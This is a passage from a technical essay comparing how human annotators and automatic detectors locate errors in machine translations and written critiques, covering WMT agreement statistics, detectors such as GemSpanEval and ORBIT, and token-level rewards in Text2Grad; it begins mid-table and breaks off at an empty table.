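| Marks that overlap by at least one character | 0.51 | 0.45 |
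| The characters marked | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Overlapping marks, both major | 0.45 | 0.32 |
| Overlapping marks, both minor | 0.33 | 0.23 |
| Segments without any error | 0.10 | 0.47 |
| Omissions | 0.36 | 0.20 |

The first row uses the most lenient rule possible, counting two marks as a match if they share even one character, yet about half the marks have no match. Disputes over boundaries can't explain this, because in most of these cases one person marked text where the other marked nothing.

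In both datasets, annotators agree less about minor errors than major ones, and they also agree less about most categories that depend on taste. In the MQM data, F1 was 0.37 for mistranslation, 0.19 for awkward wording and 0.07 for wording inappropriate to the context. The F1 of 0.10 for error-free segments is less worrying than it seems, because these segments run to several sentences and one annotator may mark an error over a single doubtful comma.

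Perrella and colleagues measured agreement between annotators with MPP, using only MQM data in which three different people had annotated every segment. F1 scores were 37% to 44% for English–German, 40% to 42% for Chinese–English and 28% to 30% for English–Chinese.

### Different annotators, different numbers of errors

If one person marks seven times as many errors as another, they can't agree on most of them. The study that introduced ESA shows how large such differences get. Kocmi and colleagues took English–German translations that WMT had already annotated with MQM and had three new groups annotate them, two with ESA and one with MQM. On the 2,027 translations that all the groups covered, the averages were:

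| Annotators | Protocol | Errors per segment | Share major |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 bilingual speakers | ESA | 0.45 | 37% |
| 10 translators | ESA | 1.00 | 32% |
| 10 professionals with MQM experience | MQM | 0.53 | 33% |
| WMT's own annotators | MQM | 3.37 | 33% |

The protocol explains little of this variation, since both the highest and the second-lowest figures come from MQM. The groups also divided their errors between major and minor in similar proportions, so the stricter annotators weren't just marking more minor errors. Popov and colleagues found a similar gap within ESA, where better-qualified annotators with more time marked 3.34 errors per segment, compared with 0.65 in WMT's data.

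Such gaps can make one-sided figures misleading. In the study by Kocmi and colleagues, WMT's MQM marks touched 93% of the ESA marks, but the ESA marks touched only 29% of WMT's. The first figure is high partly because WMT's annotators marked so much. It is also raised by segments with no ESA marks, which count as fully covered. There must have been many of these, because ESA averaged only 0.45 errors per segment.

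### The double annotation of 2025

For WMT 2025, the organizers collected two ESA annotations of every translation they had people judge, in 14 language pairs. They restricted the work to the half of the source texts that the systems had translated most differently. Lavie and colleagues then scored the second annotation against the first, as if the second annotator were a competing program. They used characters, with half credit for the wrong severity:

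| Language pair | Precision | Recall | F1, all text pooled | F1, average per segment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–Maasai | 94.7% | 92.1% | 93.4% | 96.3% |
| English–Egyptian Arabic | 79.6% | 76.4% | 78.0% | 79.3% |
| English–Serbian | 61.7% | 58.3% | 60.0% | 64.2% |
| English–Bhojpuri | 61.3% | 54.0% | 57.4% | 78.9% |
| English–Icelandic | 36.4% | 40.1% | 38.2% | 62.5% |
| English–Ukrainian | 34.8% | 39.3% | 36.9% | 72.0% |
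| Czech–German | 30.5% | 41.1% | 35.0% | 64.5% |
| English–Estonian | 33.3% | 32.9% | 33.1% | 64.8% |
| English–Italian | 30.5% | 30.6% | 30.6% | 52.2% |
| Czech–Ukrainian | 27.7% | 29.0% | 28.3% | 67.6% |
| English–Russian | 25.3% | 27.6% | 26.4% | 58.5% |
| English–Czech | 14.4% | 24.9% | 18.2% | 60.7% |
| English–Chinese | 11.8% | 12.8% | 12.3% | 59.8% |
| English–Japanese | 10.6% | 13.9% | 12.0% | 64.3% |

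Lavie and colleagues report an average F1 of 47.5% for pooled text, which others have since quoted as the human level. But the fourteen figures average 40.0%. The scoring program presumably included the two language pairs that had no second annotation and gave each 100%, since that yields exactly 47.5%. The same mistake raises the per-segment average from 67.5% to the published 71.6%.

The 40% average overstates how well annotators agree on where an error is. It falls to 27% without the four language pairs with the highest agreement, where many translations had failed completely. Systems asked for Egyptian Arabic often wrote Modern Standard Arabic, those asked for Serbian in Cyrillic used the Latin script, and the Bhojpuri was a mixture of languages. For Maasai, annotators frequently marked the whole segment because the text was invented. Two annotators who each mark a whole segment agree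 on every character without having located a specific error. Because the measure counts characters, one fully marked segment of 280 characters also counts as much as forty marked seven-letter words.

The annotators' slider scores support this reading for Arabic. According to *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, about 60% of the Egyptian Arabic translations were in the wrong variety, and alpha between the two annotators' scores was above 0.90 because both gave those translations zero. The Maasai result is harder to explain, since agreement on the scores was very low even though the marks almost coincide. Perrella and colleagues warn that the two annotations of a given translation in this dataset may not have come from different people. If the same person sometimes did both, the figures overstate agreement between people.

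At the low end, Japanese and Chinese have an F1 of 12%, so hardly any of the marked text is the same. A shortage of errors doesn't fully explain this, because Ukrainian reaches 37% with nearly the same share of error-free segments as Japanese (72.6% and 73.3% in translations from English, by the counts of Perrella and colleagues). Boundaries may matter more in Japanese and Chinese, which don't put spaces between words and often write a word with one or two characters, so an extra character can double the length of a mark. English–Chinese was also the lowest pair in the MQM data, where the annotators were certainly different people.

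The per-segment averages are so much higher because they include segments that neither annotator marked. The micro-average is F1 computed once over the pooled marked characters of the whole dataset. The macro-average is the mean of the F1 scores for each segment, with a segment that neither annotator marked counted as 100%. Suppose two annotators leave the same six of ten segments unmarked and reach only 12% on each of the other four. The macro-average is then (6 × 100% + 4 × 12%) / 10, or about 65%, and it mostly reflects agreement that there is no error. The real macro-average for Japanese is close to this.

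That makes the macro-average easy to inflate. Perrella and colleagues deleted marks at random from the output of error-detecting programs and found that the macro-average rose while the micro-average fell. The micro-average on language pairs without wholesale failures is the better measure of whether marks land on the right words.

### Oversight

Some marks have no counterpart because the other annotator didn't notice the error. Kocmi and colleagues tested attention by replacing a few words of a translation with random ones, as in "He postponed the meeting squirrels tense." Annotators using MQM marked the nonsense in 76% of cases, and those using ESA in only 56%. ESA annotators could instead register the error with a slider, and they gave the damaged version a lower score 86% of the time. A lower score is good enough for ranking systems, but it doesn't show which words are wrong.

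Kocmi and colleagues also asked annotators to repeat their work two months later. Only 29.3% of the errors an MQM annotator marked overlapped with a mark by the same person in the other round. The figure fell to 16.9% when the severity also had to match, and to 11.6% when both severity and category did. These annotators marked about a sixth as many errors as WMT's annotators had on the same texts. If someone notices one error in six, more or less at random, a second reading will find only a sixth of the errors from the first, or about 17%, which is not very far below the observed 29.3%.

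Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025), in *MQM Re-Annotation*, studied how annotators review existing marks when they can delete, change or add to them. Professional translators first annotated news translations from Chinese into English and from English into German, with three people on each segment. One of the three then reviewed their own marks and the other two reviewed each other's, without knowing whose marks they had. To check whether reviewers trusted the marks blindly, Riley and colleagues planted false marks in one document per language pair, on one or two tokens that none of the three had marked, and labelled them all major errors.

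| What reviewers did | Own marks | Another translator's marks | Planted false marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted | 10–11% | 21–25% | 71–82% |
| Changed | 6–8% | 12–13% | 4–5% |
| Kept as they were | 81–83% | 62–67% | 13–25% |
| Added, relative to existing marks | 30–41% | 55–59% | not applicable |

Translators who reviewed their own error marks kept more than four fifths of them and added another 30% to 41%. Most of the changes were therefore errors they had missed the first time, not marks they had changed their minds about. They deleted and added more when they reviewed another person's marks, and more still when the marks came from an automatic system.

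Reviewers should have removed all the planted marks, but they kept 12.8% of them in the Chinese–English data and 24.8% in the English–German data. A few people account for much of this, including one English–German reviewer who kept 78.8%. The median reviewer kept 8.8% in Chinese–English and 13.5% in English–German. This suggests that most reviewers read the marks critically, but anyone who uses reviewed marks would do well to plant a few false ones to identify the reviewers who don't.

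Riley and colleagues then compared sets of marks made by entirely separate people, so that no one could agree with a mark only because they had seen it. Reviewing produced a modest gain in character-level F1, from 0.31–0.32 to 0.36–0.37 for Chinese–English and from 0.32–0.35 to 0.38–0.39 for English–German.

### More than one defensible answer

The reviews also allow a rough estimate of how much disagreement would remain if nobody overlooked anything. Reviewers kept 75% of another translator's marks in some form for Chinese–English and 79% for English–German. Some of that was deference, because they also kept 18% and 29% of the planted marks. If they accepted every mark they agreed with, and accepted marks they disagreed with as often as planted ones, then they agreed with about 70% of the other translator's marks in both language pairs. The true share is probably somewhat lower, because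 a planted mark on a good word is easier to reject than a plausible complaint.

When two people mark the same kind of data independently, about half of one person's marks overlap with the other's. Together with the 70% acceptance rate, this suggests that of every ten marks, five have a counterpart, two are errors the second person overlooked but would have accepted, and three are things the second person wouldn't call errors. These figures come from professional translators working with MQM. Among annotators in a hurry, oversight must account for a larger share of the unmatched marks.

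The three in ten include some plain mistakes, but many must be matters of judgement. Yan and colleagues asked six experts which of two translations was better, for 40 pairs. Any two experts agreed on between 50% and 82.5% of the pairs, where chance would give 50%. One person's judgement can also change with the setting. In *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (2025), annotators marked translations singly and side by side, and some put the same error in a different category the second time, more often in Chinese–English than in English–German.

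Disagreements about an error's location matter for training, while most disagreements about its category don't. Two people can mark different locations and both be right. The two Croatian annotators had found the same fault and would probably have accepted each other's repair.

### What pooling can recover

Several annotators together can make up for each other's oversights, but how well this works depends on how their marks are combined. Suppose each of three people notices a given error half the time, independently of the others. Keeping every mark catches 87.5% of the errors, while keeping only those that at least two people made catches 50%, the same as a single annotator. If each person notices only 30% of the errors, keeping every mark catches 66% and the majority vote catches 22%, fewer than one person alone.

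False marks are a reason to prefer the majority vote. If each annotator independently marks 2% of the correct words by mistake, keeping every mark leaves false marks on about 6% of the correct words, while the majority vote leaves almost none. In a 100-word text with 95 correct words, 6% is more than five words, so keeping every mark would give about as many false marks as true ones. Scores are simpler to combine because they can be averaged. When Popov and colleagues had three ESA annotators judge every segment, the averaged scores were steadier than one annotator's, but an average score doesn't show where the errors are.

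A review avoids part of this trade-off because the second person sees each mark and can both add missing marks and remove wrong ones. The first set of marks can also come from an automatic system. Riley and colleagues found that annotators who started from a good system's marks generally agreed better with the reviewed human marks than annotators who started from nothing, and took slightly less time.

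Pooling annotations can't settle where an error is when two answers are defensible. Suppose one annotator marks "Italian" in "We don't Italian speak" and another marks "speak". If every mark is kept, both words are blamed for a single mistake. If both annotators have to agree, the mistake goes unmarked. Adding annotators would only show how many choose each word. To preserve both judgments, whoever pools the marks has to recognize them as alternatives and record one error with two possible locations, each given part of the blame.

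## How well machines find the wrong words

In *Beyond Prompts*, Popov and colleagues estimate that having one expert mark the errors in 10,000 translated segments costs about $48,920. The segments were about the length of a short paragraph, and their experts took a median of 14 minutes on each. A training run can easily produce more than 10,000 outputs, so most of the marks used in training have to come from programs.

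### Four kinds of detector

A tagger gives every token of a translation a label, such as "no error", "minor" or "major". WMT's baseline in 2025 was a tagger called xCOMET, in versions with 3.5 billion and 10.7 billion parameters. Its network is an encoder, which reads the whole text at once instead of writing from left to right, so the label for "Spanish" can depend on the words before and after it. A program then joins neighbouring tokens with the same label into a span, whose position is already known. A tagger has to learn from translations with marked errors, and xCOMET learned from MQM annotations. It can only label tokens that exist, so it can't mark a missing "well".

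A general language model can look for errors without special training. In 2023, Tom Kocmi and Christian Federmann used GPT-4 this way with GEMBA-MQM, a prompt containing brief MQM instructions, a few worked examples and a request for a list of errors. For "I don't speak Spanish!", the list might contain the word "Spanish", the category "mistranslation" and the severity "major". AutoMQM, from the same year, uses a prompt to get a similar list.

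Fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of a task, can teach a language model to write such lists the way annotators would. In *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval*, Juraska, Domhan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Gemma 3, an open-weight Google model with 27 billion parameters, to create a detector called GemSpanEval. They trained it on MQM annotations that WMT had collected since 2020, and included each translation twice, with and without a reference translation, so that the detector can work either way.

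With inline tagging, the model copies out the translation and puts tags around the errors:

`I don't speak <error severity="major">Spanish</error>!`

A model can mark errors by copying out the translation with tags around the wrong words. A program can then remove the tags, check that the remaining text matches the original, and read off the positions. Two tags with nothing between them can mark an omission, a zero-length span that a token tagger can't produce. But the model has to write out the entire translation and may change it. A team called AIP entered a system of this kind in WMT 2025, using OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o4-mini.

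### Which "Spanish"?

GEMBA-MQM and GemSpanEval return quotations, which a program then has to find in the translation. Suppose the source is "Parliamo spagnolo ma non parliamo italiano" and the translation is "We speak Spanish but we don't speak Spanish." The second "Spanish" should be "Italian". If the detector returns only the word "Spanish", a simple search marks the first one, at characters 9 to 16, which is correct, and misses the error at 36 to 43.

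In WMT's English–German MQM data from 2024, Juraska and colleagues found that 21% of error spans consisted of text that occurred more than once, often punctuation or short, common words. They therefore trained GemSpanEval to add context to any ambiguous quotation. For the training examples, they extended the quotation by one word on each side until it occurred only once. In Chinese and Japanese they extended it one character at a time. Here "speak Spanish." is enough, because the first "speak Spanish" has no full stop after it. The detector returns both the error and its context, and a program finds the context first and then the error inside it.

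The added context raised F1 on the English–German data by only 0.08 points. WMT's measure counts characters, and ambiguous spans made up 22% of all spans in GemSpanEval's WMT submission but only 5% of the marked characters. The added context probably helps more in training, where a misplaced mark does as much harm on a short word as on a long one.

Kim, Park and Kim (2026), in *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task*, use a similar two-step search. Their model quotes a region of the translation and the wrong words within it. They don't rely on character positions from the model because language models read tokens instead of characters and often miscount. FACET also reads whole documents to find names that the translator rendered inconsistently. Such an error may involve several separate places, and if FACET can't give it a single position, it leaves the error out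 of the spans.

### The contest of 2025

Lavie and colleagues compared three submitted systems and two versions of xCOMET on 16 language pairs at WMT 2025. They scored them in the same way as the second annotators. The last column of the table counts the language pairs in which each system had the highest F1:

| System | Design | Precision | Recall | F1 | Pairs led |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GemSpanEval | fine-tuned, writes a list | 27.7% | 10.9% | 13.5% | 3 |
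| xCOMET-XXL | tagger | 21.0% | 12.6% | 12.6% | 5 |
| xCOMET-XL | tagger | 19.4% | 12.4% | 12.1% | 1 |
| AIP | prompted, inline tags | 9.8% | 20.2% | 11.6% | 7 |
| AutoLQA | fine-tuned, writes a list | 15.6% | 9.7% | 9.1% | 0 |

Each figure is an average over the language pairs, so the F1 column isn't the harmonic mean of the two columns before it. Even the best system missed about nine tenths of the text that annotators had marked, and nearly three quarters of what it marked was text they had not marked.

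GemSpanEval ranked first because of English–Maasai, a language pair with many fully marked segments. It scored 35.4% on that pair, twice xCOMET-XXL's score. Without it, xCOMET-XXL would have led 12.3% to 12.0%.

On the 14 pairs with a second human annotation, GemSpanEval averaged 13.0%, compared with 40.0% for the second annotator. Leaving out the four pairs with many complete failures lowers these figures to 10% and 27%. The gap nearly closes when people agree least, as for English–Japanese, where AIP reached 10.1% and the second annotator 12.0%.

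AIP's prompt instructed the models to mark only errors they were confident about and to keep the marks as short as possible, yet it had the lowest precision and the highest recall. The trained systems marked fewer words, perhaps because their training data came from annotators who disagreed. If two annotators in five would mark a word, its most likely label is "no error", so a model that has learned to predict the most likely label will leave the word unmarked.

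The balance between precision and recall also depends on the prompt. *Rubric-as-Experts* (Xu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) varied how many MQM error types were described to Qwen3, an open-weight model. With longer lists, the model found more of the errors but also raised more false alarms. The researchers trained a small classifier to choose the list for each translation, and reached a word-level F1 of 33.8% on WMT's 2023 Chinese–English data. Recall was close to 70%, so precision must have been about 22%.

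General language models aren't necessarily better than taggers at finding errors. In *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (2026), the tagger xCOMET-XXL had an F1 of 0.28 against human marks, while Llama 4 had 0.13 because it found very few of the errors.

### Expert-level scores in 2026

For *Beyond Prompts*, published in October 2026, Popov and colleagues had three experts mark each of 600 English–Russian translations under the RATE protocol. They treated two experts' marks as the standard, scored the third expert against each of them, and averaged the results. They scored every detector in the same way, and also less qualified annotators:

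| Who or what made the marks | Precision | Recall | F1 | Major errors found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third expert | 44.3% | 46.8% | 45.5% | 65.3% |
| Assessors without translation training | 47.1% | 39.3% | 42.8% | 55.7% |
| WMT's own ESA annotators | 61.9% | 12.3% | 20.6% | 26.6% |
| xCOMET-XXL | 36.4% | 18.3% | 24.3% | 33.5% |
| GEMBA-MQM prompt with GPT-5.4 | 43.0% | 24.6% | 31.3% | 45.0% |
| ORBIT-SC, one call to GPT-5.4 | 46.2% | 51.5% | 48.7% | 74.7% |
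| ORBIT-MC, three models combined | 45.8% | 60.3% | 52.1% | 82.0% |

These scores can't be compared directly with those from WMT 2025. Popov and colleagues count overlapping marks instead of characters, ignore severity when calculating F1, and use annotators who mark far more errors. These differences seem to affect the scores a lot, since xCOMET-XXL scored 11.5% on English–Russian at WMT 2025 and 24.3% here. But they can't explain why ORBIT-SC scores twice as high as xCOMET-XXL on the same translations.

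Much of the improvement comes from the prompt. GEMBA-MQM and ORBIT-SC both use GPT-5.4 in these tests, but their F1 scores are 17 points apart. ORBIT-SC combines short RATE instructions with two worked examples, chosen to cover about 85% of the protocol's categories and severities. Several experts had discussed the examples until they agreed on the marks. The quality of the examples mattered. In earlier tests with GPT-5.2, the detector scored 39.3% with detailed instructions and no separate worked examples. Adding examples from WMT's 2025 annotations lowered the score to 37.0%, while adding two of the agreed examples instead raised it to 44.8%.

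The choice of model matters too. With the same ORBIT-SC prompt, DeepSeek-V3.2 marked about 12 errors per segment, more than twice as many as an expert, and its F1 was only 24.6%.

ORBIT-MC collects separate reports from GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Claude merges them. Popov and colleagues preferred merging to a majority vote because a vote would need a rule for deciding when differently placed marks refer to the same error. They attribute the gain mainly to the variety of models, but merging repeated runs of a single model gave 50.8%, so more than half of the gain over ORBIT-SC may come from reading the translation several times.

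For 10,000 segments, ORBIT-SC with GPT-5.4 costs about $85 and ORBIT-MC about $1,720. Training involves many outputs, so a three-point difference in F1 may not justify paying twenty times as much.

### When boundaries count

*Beyond Prompts* uses the lenient any-overlap rule, which tends to favour longer marks. Popov and colleagues chose it to check whether a detector had found the annotated error, even if it marked different boundaries.

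In an appendix, they test two alternatives. One is MPP, which gives partial credit according to how much two marks overlap. The other asks GPT-5.4 to decide whether two marks describe the same error. The table gives F1 under all three rules, with some of the MPP figures worked out from the reported drops in precision and recall:

| Who or what made the marks | Any overlap | MPP | Same error, judged by GPT-5.4 |
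|---|---|---|---|
| Third expert | 45.5% | 40.2% | 53.1% |
| ORBIT-SC with GPT-5.4 | 48.7% | 34.8% | 52–54% |
| ORBIT-SC with Claude Opus 4.6 | 47.3% | 36.8% | 54.1% |
| ORBIT-SC with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.9% | 39.6% | 51.7% |

Under MPP, the expert beats all three versions of ORBIT-SC. ORBIT-MC also loses much more precision than recall under this rule. If its losses are similar to those of the single-call versions, its F1 would be between 36% and 41%, and it would no longer clearly lead the expert. ORBIT-MC still leads at 56.4% when GPT-5.4 does the matching, but GPT-5.4 also supplies one of ORBIT-MC's three reports and may share its biases.

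The reversal happens because the detectors mark too much text around each error. Dividing precision under MPP by precision under the lenient rule gives the average share of a matched mark that lies inside the expert's mark. This share is about 87% for the third expert, 72% for Gemini, 65% for Claude and 58% for GPT-5.4. The same calculation for recall shows that the detectors' marks cover at least 95% of the expert's mark on average.

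MPP is the most relevant of the three tests because training penalizes any correct words that a wide mark covers. On MPP, a single call to a language model has so far scored slightly below an expert in English–Russian.

### Annotators who mark less

A detector that works well under one protocol may mark too much under another. Popov and colleagues tried ORBIT on WMT data for five other language pairs, still using the lenient matching rule:

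| Language pair and protocol | Second annotator | ESA instructions only | ORBIT-SC | ORBIT-MC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German, MQM | 35.7% | 36.4% | 39.2% | 39.7% |
| Chinese–English, MQM | 42.9% | 42.9% | 50.0% | 49.9% |
| Czech–German, ESA | 27.2% | 32.1% | 28.3% | 30.4% |
| English–Italian, ESA | 22.6% | 22.7% | 19.4% | 18.2% |
| English–Chinese, ESA | 16.7% | 21.7% | 18.3% | 16.1% |

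ORBIT did well on the MQM data. On the ESA data, a prompt adapted from the instructions for human annotators beat both versions of ORBIT in all three language pairs. ESA annotators mark relatively few errors, so many of a thorough detector's marks count as false alarms. For English–Italian, ORBIT-MC found 70.1% of the errors the annotators marked, but only 10.5% of its marks matched theirs.

It is hard to say how many of the other marks are wrong, because human annotations can be sparse. For English–Russian, the ESA annotators found only 12.3% of the errors that experts marked, though their precision was 61.9%. A detector scored against their annotations would lose points for marking the errors they missed.

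Machine Translate's *WMT26* lists the WMT 2026 organizers' findings on automatic evaluation under the title "Compact Open Models are Competitive Quality Evaluators". The task also covers scoring translations and recognizing error-free ones, so a good evaluator isn't necessarily good at locating errors. In *CompactQE*, Guttmann, Fraś and colleagues had open models with fewer than 30 billion parameters produce scores, error lists and corrections in a single pass, and found them highly competitive at ranking translation systems.

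Kim and colleagues tested FACET with and without its check for inconsistent names and terms. The check changed the scores of 10.1% of the items but did not change the overall ranking of the translation systems.

### Labels from people and labels from a model

Human marks are the standard for judging an error detector, but they may not be enough to train a good one. Cohere, a company that develops language models, trained a translation model that can also detect errors. In *North Small Translate*, Kocmi, Bérard and colleagues (2026) report that training on human labels alone gave results only marginally better than their baseline and far behind the best models. They suggest that inconsistent annotations may be the reason.

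They switched to synthetic labels, with a strong language model marking the errors and assigning scores. The labels covered only mistakes that translation systems had actually made. The team used two versions of inline tags, one with severities only, as in ESA, and one that added MQM categories, which let them train a single model on both protocols.

Other results also suggest that human labels are inconsistent. When Juraska and colleagues trained a version of GemSpanEval on the Japanese–Chinese data from WMT 2024 and tested it on the same data, its F1 was only 37.1%. They think two passes through the data were too few for it to memorize the marks, but consistent marks would have been easier to learn. Gemma 3 scored 28.4% on this language pair without fine-tuning and 25.3% after fine-tuning on earlier years. Juraska and colleagues point out that annotators' behaviour varies considerably between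 years and languages. Inconsistent labels could also explain why the WMT examples made GPT-5.2 worse in *Beyond Prompts*.

A model that labels every translation by the same rules gives the new detector more consistent labels to learn from, but those labels may still be wrong. If the labelling model marks too many words around each error, the detector learns to do the same, and testing it against more of that model's labels won't reveal the problem. Labels that several experts have agreed on can be both consistent and accurate, but they cost even more than ordinary expert labels. *Beyond Prompts* needed only two such examples per prompt, which suggests that even a small, carefully prepared set could help considerably.

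### Matching experts who only partly agree

The third expert's F1 of 45.5% measures how well experts agree with one another, and a detector can exceed it without judging translations better. Suppose a long text has 20 debatable places, and each expert objects to a random half of them. Two experts share 5 of their 10 marks on average, for an F1 of 50%. A detector that marks all 20 places has a precision of 50% against either expert, but its recall is 100%, which raises its F1 to 67%.

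ORBIT-MC's results partly follow this pattern. Its precision is about the same as the third expert's, and its higher F1 comes entirely from higher recall. On a second set of 600 translations, it made 8.09 marks per segment, while the experts made 5.60.

On major errors, ORBIT-MC agreed better with the experts than they did with one another, at least when any overlap counts as a match. It found 82.0% of the major errors in the standard, compared with 65.3% for the third expert. Of the errors it marked as major, 70.6% matched the standard, compared with 65.3% of the expert's, so marking more errors can't explain its results.

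Popov and colleagues also showed ORBIT-MC's reports to the experts who had annotated the second set. After reading them, the experts made 7.04 marks per segment, up from 5.60, so some of ORBIT-MC's apparent false alarms were probably errors the experts had overlooked. The experts may also have accepted some marks out of deference, as reviewers did with planted false marks in the study by Riley and colleagues, so the increase doesn't show how many of the added marks were right.

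Labels with equal F1 scores can also differ in how useful they are for training. Popov and colleagues drew on 35 experts, and when many people share the work, some of their individual biases cancel out. A single detector applies the same biases to every output. If GPT-5.4 tends to include the verb when it marks a wrong object, it will mark "speak" along with "Spanish" thousands of times.

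## From a critique in words to spans in the text

Translation annotators highlight errors in the text itself. When a critic instead writes a paragraph about a text, someone else has to split the paragraph into individual objections and find the words each one concerns, though some objections don't concern any particular words.

### Four kinds of objection

Suppose a woman asks an internet forum for advice. Anna, her flatmate of three years, is moving out in June and has asked for her half of the deposit. The landlord will return the deposit only when both tenants have left, and the woman can't afford to pay Anna herself. A model summarizes the post as "Anna is moving out in July and wants her deposit back. They have been flatmates for three years. The writer wants to refuse."

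A critic writes, "'July' is wrong. The sentence about how long they have lived together adds nothing. There is no mention of the landlord, who is holding the deposit until both tenants leave. The whole thing reads like a police report."

The complaint about the month quotes the summary, so a program can search for "July" and find it at characters 22 to 26. This works if the critic copies the words exactly and they occur only once. If the critic had written "She leaves in June", the search would find nothing, and a reader would have to notice that "June" contradicts "July".

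The complaint about the needless sentence describes a passage without quoting it. Most readers would mark the whole second sentence, characters 55 to 96. But "flatmates" explains who Anna is, so a reader who wants to keep that detail would mark only "for three years".

The complaint about the landlord is about missing information, so there is no wrong word to mark. The information could go after "back", after "refuse" or in place of the second sentence. The second sentence doesn't contain the fault, though someone might blame it for taking up the space if the summary has a length limit.

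The complaint about tone applies to the whole summary, because all three sentences are short and flat and none contributes more to the problem than the others. A span covering all 124 characters would give no more information than a low score. Complaints about length and structure often can't be tied to a particular span either. If a summary is ten words too long, several different cuts would fix it, so no particular ten words are the error.

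| Objection | Kind | Span in the summary |
|---|---|---|
| The month is wrong | quotes the text | 22 to 26 |
| One sentence adds nothing | describes a passage | 55 to 96, or part of it |
| The landlord is missing | something missing | none |
| It reads like a police report | concerns the whole | none, or 0 to 124 |

Real critiques mix these kinds. In an example from Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, experts compared two sets of short adverts for a product called Tips. They objected that one set left out the product's name, used hashtags and exceeded a 100-character limit, and that the other left out the idea of playing in advance. Of these four objections, only the one about hashtags refers to specific text that an annotator could highlight.

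### Splitting a critique into claims

*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* used GPT-5 to split human critiques of this sort into single claims. The researchers instructed it to keep specific problems, merge duplicates, drop vague or contradictory remarks, and add no criticism of its own. They read 93 of the results and found that the claims faithfully reflected the original critiques. The final set has 1,000 critiques with three to seven claims each, between four and five on average.

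Dropping vague remarks makes the claims easier to compare, but it can remove a real complaint. "It reads like a police report" is subjective and refers to nothing in particular, so GPT-5 might well discard it, and training on the remaining claims wouldn't correct the tone.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, keep more of the critique. They use human critiques to train models that compare two responses, and they evaluate those models partly by splitting the critiques those models write into separate points. They instruct GPT-5.5 to separate independent points, preserve each one's qualifications, and keep even vague praise and unsupported assertions. GPT-5.5 must also support every claim with an exact quotation from the critique. A program can then check that the quotation appears there, which guards against objections that GPT-5.5 has invented.

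These quotations come from the critique, so they don't show where the fault is in the text it criticizes. For the forum summary, the claim "the landlord is missing" would come with the quotation "There is no mention of the landlord", which doesn't occur in the summary. Quotations from the critique were enough for Li and colleagues, who only needed to compare critiques with one another. For training on spans, each claim would also need a quotation from the summary, and the splitter would need to be able to return "none".

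Splitting also makes it possible to score a critique claim by claim. During training, Li and colleagues have one model list up to five points that a good critique should cover, and another label each point as matched, missing or incorrect. With $m$ matched points, $u$ missing and $e$ incorrect, the critique's score is

$$q = \frac{2m}{2m + u + 2e}$$

Suppose a model reviews the forum summary and the list contains the human critic's four objections. The model's review mentions the wrong month, omits the landlord and the tone, and praises the second sentence as useful background. Its score is 2/(2 + 2 + 2), or 0.33. If the review had not mentioned the second sentence, the score would have been 2/(2 + 3), or 0.40. It makes sense to penalize a false statement more than an omission, since in training a false complaint would put blame on good words.

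Even with this reward, the models rarely make the same points as people. On pairs where every model in the comparison preferred the same response as the human critic, the F1 between a model's claims and the human's was 18% for a model with 4 billion parameters and 19% for one with 12 billion, up from 15% for the larger model without the reward. Bigger models do better, but in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* the best of 19 models, each allowed five claims, recovered only about 40% of the human claims.

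Some of this gap would probably exist between two people as well. Three annotators reviewed each of 350 pieces of creative writing for the same study, and the researchers discarded 143 because the annotators disagreed. Still, a program could correctly locate the words each of a model's objections refers to and miss most of what a human critic would have objected to.

### Text2Grad

In *Text2Grad*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a complete system that turns critiques into rewards for individual tokens. They tested it on summaries of Reddit posts, answers to open-ended questions and Python programs.

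GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, reasons about an output, then writes a one-paragraph critique and lists good and poor phrases from the text. For summaries, it may list at most two phrases of each kind. It must quote each phrase exactly, and the critique must support each choice. A program then finds each phrase in the text and matches its characters to the policy's tokens. It fails to find 0.9% of the phrases in code, 1.3% in summaries and 2.5% in answers to open-ended questions.

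A smaller model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, learns from these examples to produce the critique and the lists itself. This is the reward model, which judges the policy's outputs during training. Each token $t$ gets a reward of

$$\delta_t = \begin{cases} +1 & \text{if it lies in a good phrase} \\ -1 & \text{if it lies in a poor phrase} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

PPO then uses these rewards to calculate each token's advantage.

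Suppose the reward model listed "July" and the whole second sentence of the forum summary as poor. If each word and full stop were one token, 9 of the 26 tokens would get −1, eight for the needless sentence and one for the factual error. The scheme does not record which objection matters more.

### How well the reward model finds the phrases

Wang and colleagues compared the reward model's token labels with GPT-4o's. They also asked three people with relevant expertise to check 100 examples of each task. The last column gives the share of the reward model's annotations that these people considered correct:

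| Task | Positive tokens: precision | Positive tokens: recall | Negative tokens: precision | Negative tokens: recall | Human approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.43 | 86% |
| Open-ended questions | 0.66 | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.22 | 82% |
| Code | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.84 | 0.71 | 94% |

The reward model locates faults best in code. GPT-4o had test results and error messages when it labelled the programs, which probably made its labels more consistent and easier to learn. On open-ended questions, the reward model missed 78% of the tokens that GPT-4o had marked as negative. GPT-4o listed 812 poor phrases in the test answers and the reward model listed 528, but only 167 phrases appeared on both lists with exactly the same boundaries.

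Wang and colleagues consider precision more important than recall, because a missed token only loses some signal while a reward with the wrong sign pushes the model the wrong way. This is reasonable, but it makes the result for open-ended questions look worse, because more than half of the tokens the reward model penalized there were ones GPT-4o had not marked as negative.

The human approval rates look much better, partly because approving a mark is easier than making the same one independently. Translators who reviewed a colleague's marks accepted many that they hadn't made themselves. The people checking Text2Grad judged whether the critique was accurate and whether it justified the chosen phrases, so a plausible phrase could pass even if a better one existed. A high approval rate also doesn't show how many faults the reward model missed.

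### Training results

The table compares Text2Grad with ordinary PPO, which gives one score to the whole output. It also includes a version in which GPT-4o labelled the phrases without first explaining what was good or bad about the output.

| Task and measure | PPO | Text2Grad without explanations | Text2Grad |
|---|---|---|---|
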